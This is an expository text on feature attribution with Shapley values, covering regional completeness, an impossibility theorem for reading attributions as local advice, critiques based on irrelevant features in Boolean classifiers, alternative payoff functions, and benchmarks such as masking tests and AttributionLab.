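A faster method can still keep the exact sum. *ESENSC* (2026) keeps the efficiency axiom and replaces some of the others. Its attributions depend only on the payoffs with no features, one feature, all but one feature, and all features. With 30 features, that is 62 payoffs instead of about a billion. In the paper's tests, the attributions closely matched exact Shapley values.

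### Sums within regions

Charges that add up exactly to the whole group's bill can still be too high for part of the group. In the heating oil example, A and B together pay 715 euros, although the supplier would charge only 710 to deliver to the two of them, so they would be better off without C. The energy formula avoids this as long as the steps stay the same, because it never assigns a group of requests more than the whole shared energy of a step it is in.

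Weiss Haddad, Barkan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Soft Local Completeness* that an exact sum over a whole image is too weak a requirement. An analyst could meet it by giving every pixel the same attribution, scaled to match the total, which would explain nothing. They ask instead that, for each of many different regions, the attributions approximately match the model's output when it is given only that region.

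In their example, a classifier's probability for "great grey owl" is 0.8 higher for a photograph than for a black image. The difference stays at 0.8 when they black out any of three areas around the owl. If the attributions are never negative and those in the visible part must always add up to 0.8, the blacked-out areas get zero and the whole 0.8 goes to the strip that stayed visible every time, which contains the owl.

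It is often impossible to match every region exactly. In the game where all three features must be present, each single feature has a payoff of zero, so each attribution would have to be zero, but the three would also have to add up to 1. The method therefore minimises the average squared mismatch over a set M of random masks:

$$\frac{1}{2|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\frac{1}{|m|}\Big[r(m)-\sum_{i\in m}a_i\Big]^2.$$

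Here m is the set of visible pixels, |m| is the number of pixels in m, a_i is the attribution of pixel i, and r(m) is the model's output for the masked image minus its output for a black image. Two further terms favour smooth maps with few highlighted pixels.

The compromise can be far from the total. In the three-feature game, if all seven non-empty masks are equally common and we leave out the extra terms, each feature gets 1/12, so the attributions add up to 1/4 instead of 1.

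Weiss Haddad and colleagues compared the method with 14 others on several image classifiers. For one network and 10,000 photographs, it scored 60.5 for insertion, where higher is better, and 9.1 for deletion, where lower is better. Integrated gradients, which is designed to give an exact sum, scored 44.1 and 11.2. The best scores among the competing methods were 59.7 for insertion and 10.4 for deletion.

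These tests favour a method that fits the model's outputs on masked images, because they also mask images. A test with pictures of birds is more independent, because it removes whole parts of a bird and the classifier has seen such pictures in training. The method scored 0.78 on one network, against 0.73 for the best competitor, and 0.88 against 0.87 on another. It did worse at outlining objects, where its overlap with outlines drawn by people was 0.56, compared with 0.66 for the best method. None of the 14 competitors uses Shapley values, so the experiments don't show whether approximate sums within regions work better than Shapley values with an exact total.

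## Predicting a model's behaviour from its attributions

Suppose the models f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x² each have one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. A single feature gets the whole change in output, so its attribution is 1 in both models. But raising the feature from 1 to 1.1 raises the output of f to 1.1 and lowers the output of g to 0.77.

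If the output is a credit score, an applicant who reads the attribution of 1 as advice to increase the feature will raise their score under f but lower it under g. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Anyone who can run the model can check such a reading without a label by seeing how the output changes near the input.

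### The impossibility theorem

A user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has near an input, for example whether its output rises or falls as one feature increases. The user sees only the attributions and answers "rises" or "falls", perhaps with some randomness. Let p be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all the models with the rising behaviour, and q the lowest over all those with the falling behaviour. The theorem is

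$$p+q\le 1.$$

Guessing reaches this limit, so no way of reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, and always answering "rises" gives 1 + 0.

The theorem has conditions on the attribution method, the input and the model. The method must satisfy efficiency and a property that Bilodeau and colleagues call linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with marginal removal have this property. Shapley values with conditional removal don't, since in the copied-feature example they gave 0.25 to a feature the model ignores. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional removal but leave the proof to future work.

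The feature must also be able to vary over an interval around its current value, and some of the baseline must lie outside that interval. Finally, the set of possible models must include functions that follow either behaviour inside the interval and straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but linear models don't. For a linear model, the user can calculate the slope from the attribution if they know how far the feature is from its baseline.

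### Why the attributions can't separate the two models

The proof uses two models that behave differently near the input but have the same attributions. Linearity allows each feature to be treated separately. A single feature's attribution is the output at the input minus the average output over the baseline. The model's behaviour near the input determines the output there, but the baseline average can still take any value.

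For example, let the input be 1, the baseline 0 and the interval 0.8 to 1.2. Inside the interval, one model outputs x and the other outputs 2 − x, so the first rises, the second falls, and both output 1 at the input. Below 0.8, each model continues as a straight line. If the first line has a slope of 1 and the second 1.5, both models output 0 at the baseline and both attributions are 1. If the slopes are 6 and 6.5, both models output −4 at the baseline and both attributions are 5.

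Any test based on the attributions must therefore return "rises" with the same probability for both models. If that probability is 70%, the test is right 70% of the time for the first model and 30% for the second. These accuracies add up to 100%, so the test's worst-case accuracies for the two correct answers, taken over all models, can't add up to more.

The proof doesn't use the Shapley weights, so replacing them with the weights of another efficient and linear method wouldn't help. The difficulty comes from efficiency, which ties the attribution to the model's output at a baseline that may be far from the input. The gradient, which is the slope at the input, doesn't satisfy efficiency, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can reliably detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature if the interval is small enough.

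### From the worst case to trained networks

A guarantee must hold for every model, including strange ones that nobody would train, so the theorem doesn't show how often attributions mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues address this gap in two ways.

Their first answer averages over simple models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and an input of 1. They state that the attribution and the slope differ in sign for at least a quarter of these models, but their proof also requires the baseline inputs to average zero, which the statement leaves out. With n = 2 and baseline inputs of −0.8 and 0.8, equally common, the signs differ for about 31% of models. With 0.8 as the only baseline input, which meets the stated conditions, they differ for only about 2%, because that baseline is so close to the input that the attribution is almost a local comparison.

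The second answer comes from an experiment on eight data sets. Five were tables, about wine, credit approval, chess, proteins and the age of shellfish, and three were collections of images. For each data set, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test inputs. To measure how the output actually responded to a feature, they made 20 copies of each input and moved that feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range. They then tried to predict from the attributions whether increasing the feature would raise the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

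For almost every combination of task and data set, Shapley values and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing. The results were similar whether the features moved by up to 50% or 1% of their range. On tabular data, the gradient and two other local methods, SmoothGrad and LIME, sometimes did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

The first task used a crude rule, though, predicting a rise whenever the attribution exceeded some threshold. This fails even for a linear model. In the diabetes example, the blood serum measurement had an attribution of about −6 because the patient's value was below average, but its coefficient was positive, so raising it would raise the prediction. A user who knew that the value was below average could reverse the sign and get the right answer. Consistent with this explanation, integrated gradients generally gave better results when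 the baseline was each feature's minimum, so that no feature was below its baseline, than when it was the average.

This doesn't explain the poor results on the second task, which ignored the sign. But a feature close to its average can get a small attribution there even if the model depends strongly on it.

### Running the model instead

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. For example, a lender can learn whether a higher income would raise a credit score by changing the income and computing the score again.

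Finding the true answers by running the model can take fewer model runs than computing an explanation. In the experiment, the true answers took 20 runs per feature, or 200 for an input with ten features. The Shapley values for the tables combined 500 subsets with 100 baseline inputs, which can take 50,000 runs for each input.

Questions about several features at once are harder to answer. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark on an X-ray. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that running each model about 20,000 times would detect more than 90% of those whose output moves by over 1% when the pixels change by up to 5%, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

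Shapley values, however, are meant to compare a model's output with a baseline. In the opening example, the attribution of 1 is correct for both f and g because the output is 1 higher than the baseline. Chen and colleagues' loan test matched this use more closely, since it replaced features with their averages, and marginal attributions did well. The theorem counts against using attributions as local advice, but the comparison with the baseline remains valid.

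When a model has several features, a feature's attribution may not equal the change in output from setting that feature back to its baseline value. Suppose a model multiplies two features, the input is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). Each feature has an attribution of 0.5, but setting either one back to 0 lowers the output by 1.

People use attributions to predict how changing a feature would affect the output. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. The theorem doesn't apply directly to this case, because a trial either applies a rule or doesn't, so there is no interval of values, but a Shapley value of zero can also be misleading for yes-or-no features.

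### A rejected loan application

A Boolean classifier has features and outputs that are all 0 or 1. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) reported misleading scores, found by searching through all possible Boolean classifiers with up to four features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) extended the result to classifiers with more features.

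One of the four-feature classifiers can be read as a rule for approving loans. The features are whether the first referee supports the application, whether the second does, whether the application is long or short, and which referee is assigned to it if it is short. The bank approves a long application only if both referees support it, and a short one only if the assigned referee does. In one case, both referees oppose a short application assigned to the second referee, so the bank rejects it.

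Huang and Marques-Silva call a set of features sufficient if their current values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set with no unnecessary members. Here, one such set contains both referees' opposition, and the only other contains the second referee's opposition and the assignment to that referee, which together rule out approval for both long and short applications. Application length is in neither set, so it is irrelevant.

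The table gives the payoffs, which are the shares of applications that the bank would approve if all combinations of features were equally common.

| Known opposition | No other feature known | Short | Assigned to second referee | Short and assigned to second referee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither referee | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| First referee | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Second referee | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
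| Both referees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley values are −0.125 for the first referee, −0.333 for the second, +0.083 for the short form and 0 for the assignment. They add up to −0.375, which is the decision (0) minus the average (0.375). The irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score, and the assignment, which is relevant, gets zero.

The assignment's attribution is zero because its effects cancel. It raises the chance of approval if only the first referee's opposition is known, and lowers it by the same amount if only the second's is known. The assignment can still matter, because if the first referee came to support the application, reassigning it to that referee would get it approved.

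The short form gets a positive score because short applications are approved more often on average. This doesn't break the null player axiom, since the form changes several payoffs. The score of 0.083 is correct as a statement about average approval rates, but it doesn't mean the form affected this decision.

An irrelevant feature can even get the largest score. Another of their classifiers outputs 1 if its fourth feature is 1 and exactly two of the other three are 1. When all four are 1, the first three features make the output 0 whatever the fourth is, yet the fourth gets +0.17 and the others get −0.12 each.

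### How often this happens

Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such classifiers exist for arbitrarily many features, but this doesn't show that they are common. For four features, they show that at least 249 of the 65,536 possible classifiers give a non-zero score to an irrelevant feature, though they describe this bound as loose.

In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva counted the inputs for which some irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than some relevant one. This happened for 151 of 768 inputs to a published decision tree that diagnoses meningitis, and for 82 of 486 inputs to a textbook tree about ripe fruit. For five other classifiers built from public data, the share ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. The counts for the two trees give every possible combination of feature values equal weight, so they don't show how many real patients would be affected.

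The meningitis tree predicted the disease for one patient who was over five years old and had no skin spots. The patient's age and rural home were together enough for this prediction, as were age and lack of vomiting. The absence of spots was irrelevant but had an attribution of −0.143, while the rural home and the lack of vomiting had 0.045 each. A doctor might still want to know that the absence of spots counts against the diagnosis on average, but would be wrong to expect this prediction to depend on it.

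Huang and Marques-Silva consider the objection that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. They reply that they can't see what a score could mean if it is zero for a decisive feature and large for an unnecessary one. The loan example suggests that such a score measures how learning the feature changes the average output. But they also quote an earlier claim that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets zero. Readers would naturally take this to cover the short form, so the two are right to criticize it.

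### Changing the payoff function

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva later narrowed their criticism. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) blames the payoff function rather than the Shapley value and proposes replacements for that function. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) takes the same position.

Their example model has two yes-or-no features, x1 and x2. It outputs 1 whenever x1 is 1. When x1 is 0, it outputs −0.5 if x2 is 0 and 1.5 if x2 is 1. The table compares three payoff functions for the input (1, 1).

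| Payoff | Neither | x1 only | x2 only | Both | x1 gets | x2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Share of inputs with the same output | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 if the output is guaranteed, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

When the payoff is the average output, x2 gets all the credit, although x1 alone guarantees the output. Under the other two payoffs, x2 gets no credit.

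Of the first three payoffs, only the third always gives zero to irrelevant features and a positive score to relevant ones. A relevant feature belongs to some sufficient set that stops being sufficient without it, so adding it to the rest of that set raises the payoff by 1. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient set into a sufficient one, so it contributes nothing. A fourth payoff, which is 1 if changing only the features in the set could change the output, gives the same Shapley values as the third.

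In the loan example, the third payoff gives the second referee 0.67, the first referee 0.17, the assignment 0.17 and the short form 0. These scores have no signs, so they no longer show that short applications have a better chance. They also add up to 1 for every input of every classifier whose output can vary, so the total is fixed in advance, like the similarity of an input to itself.

The second payoff is easier to compute, because the analyst can run ordinary SHAP software on a model that outputs 1 when the original output stays the same and 0 when it changes. Létoffé and colleagues compared this method with standard SHAP on six small decision trees with 112 inputs. Standard SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the new method never did. But the trees came from the earlier papers about this problem. For a Boolean classifier, the second payoff is the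 same as the original one or its mirror image, so it would not fix the loan example.

The third payoff can be much harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the corrected scores is NP-hard for some classifiers whose ordinary Shapley values can be computed quickly, so no fast general method is known or expected.

When the output is a continuous number, the analyst must also decide how large a difference counts as a change. In the two-feature example, if differences of up to 0.5 are ignored, then x2 is also enough to guarantee the output, and each feature gets 0.5. Létoffé and colleagues state this tolerance, but their calculations treat a difference of exactly 0.5 as a change. An anomaly score or a similarity usually has no natural tolerance, although a detector's alarm threshold could serve as one.

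### Masking tests

Insertion and deletion tests don't need a list of relevant features, but they are partly circular. If the test removes features in the same way as the attribution method, each point on the deletion curve is a payoff from the game that produced the attributions. The test can then show whether the feature ranking summarises those payoffs well, but not whether the payoffs describe the model sensibly.

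In the copied-feature example, where the model uses x1 and ignores its copy x2, marginal removal of x1 lowers the payoff from 1 to 0.5, while conditional removal leaves it at 1 because x2 reveals the value of x1. Each test's result therefore agrees with the assumptions behind its own removal rule.

A test that masks inputs differently from the attribution method is more independent of it, but the method may then score worse just because its baseline differs from the test's. Masked inputs can also be unlike anything in the training data, which may make the output fall even if the masked pixels were unimportant.

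### A network with known answers

One way to avoid these problems is to use a model whose relevant features are known. For several earlier benchmarks, researchers trained networks on artificial data after choosing which features determined the label. But a network may learn to use other features. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images where objects in the centre and at the edges were both supposed to matter. The network reached 100% accuracy while ignoring the centre.

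Zhang and colleagues therefore set a network's weights by hand to find the most common colour among several coloured patches on a plain background. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 parameters. The first layers detect each colour by its exact red, green and blue values, and later layers count the pixels. Pixels of the chosen colour raise that colour's score, pixels of the other patches lower it, and background pixels have no effect.

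They gave each attribution map an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the total absolute attribution that falls on relevant pixels. Recall is the average absolute attribution of the relevant pixels, after rescaling the map to lie between −1 and 1. Suppose two relevant pixels get 1 and 0.5, and two irrelevant ones get 0.5 and 0. Precision, recall and F1 are then all 0.75. A method passed if it scored at least 0.5.

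Integrated gradients passed when the baseline was the true background colour, a very dark grey (RGB 20, 20, 20), but failed when the baseline was black. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed when Zhang and colleagues ignored the signs but failed when they scored positive and negative attributions separately.

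Exact Shapley values would not necessarily have the same problem. With the background as the baseline, all pixels of the chosen colour are interchangeable, so symmetry would give them equal attributions, and background pixels would get zero. Zhang and colleagues designed the network so that its correct answers agree with these axioms. The benchmark can therefore reveal a poor approximation or baseline, but it can't test whether the axioms suit feature attribution.

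Zhang and colleagues also used the network to evaluate the masking tests. They ranked attribution methods by masking results and by agreement with the known answers, then correlated the two rankings. They repeated this with a version of the network that responds unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, as a trained network might. A third test, Sensitivity-N, removes random groups of features and correlates the change in output with the sum of each group's attributions.

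| Test | Predictable network | Unpredictable response to new colours |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

With unfamiliar colours, the insertion test was useless for choosing between methods. Even with the predictable network, it agreed only moderately with the known answers. These results come from one artificial task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and they did not study language models or other transformers. A method that fails on a simple network may well be unreliable elsewhere, but passing doesn't show that it will work on a trained network.

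### Which checks involve the sum

Doubling every attribution breaks efficiency whenever the total isn't zero. It therefore provides a simple way to see which checks depend on the sum.

| Check | What it tests | Result if every attribution doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up the attributions | The sum | Fails |
| Insertion and deletion | The order | Unchanged |
| Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments | The order, with signs in one task and without in the other | Unchanged |
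| Comparison with relevant features | Which scores are zero, and the order by absolute size | Unchanged |
| Sensitivity-N | Relative sizes of groups' sums | Unchanged |
| AttributionLab | Location and relative size, with or without signs | Unchanged |

Only the first check tests efficiency, and a program can pass both it and a ranking test but still get the amounts wrong. If two features should get 11 and 9 but a faulty program gives them 15 and 5, both the sum and the order are correct. Comparing the results with exact Shapley values, as Luo and colleagues did for energy bills, would reveal the error but not whether the payoff function was a good choice.
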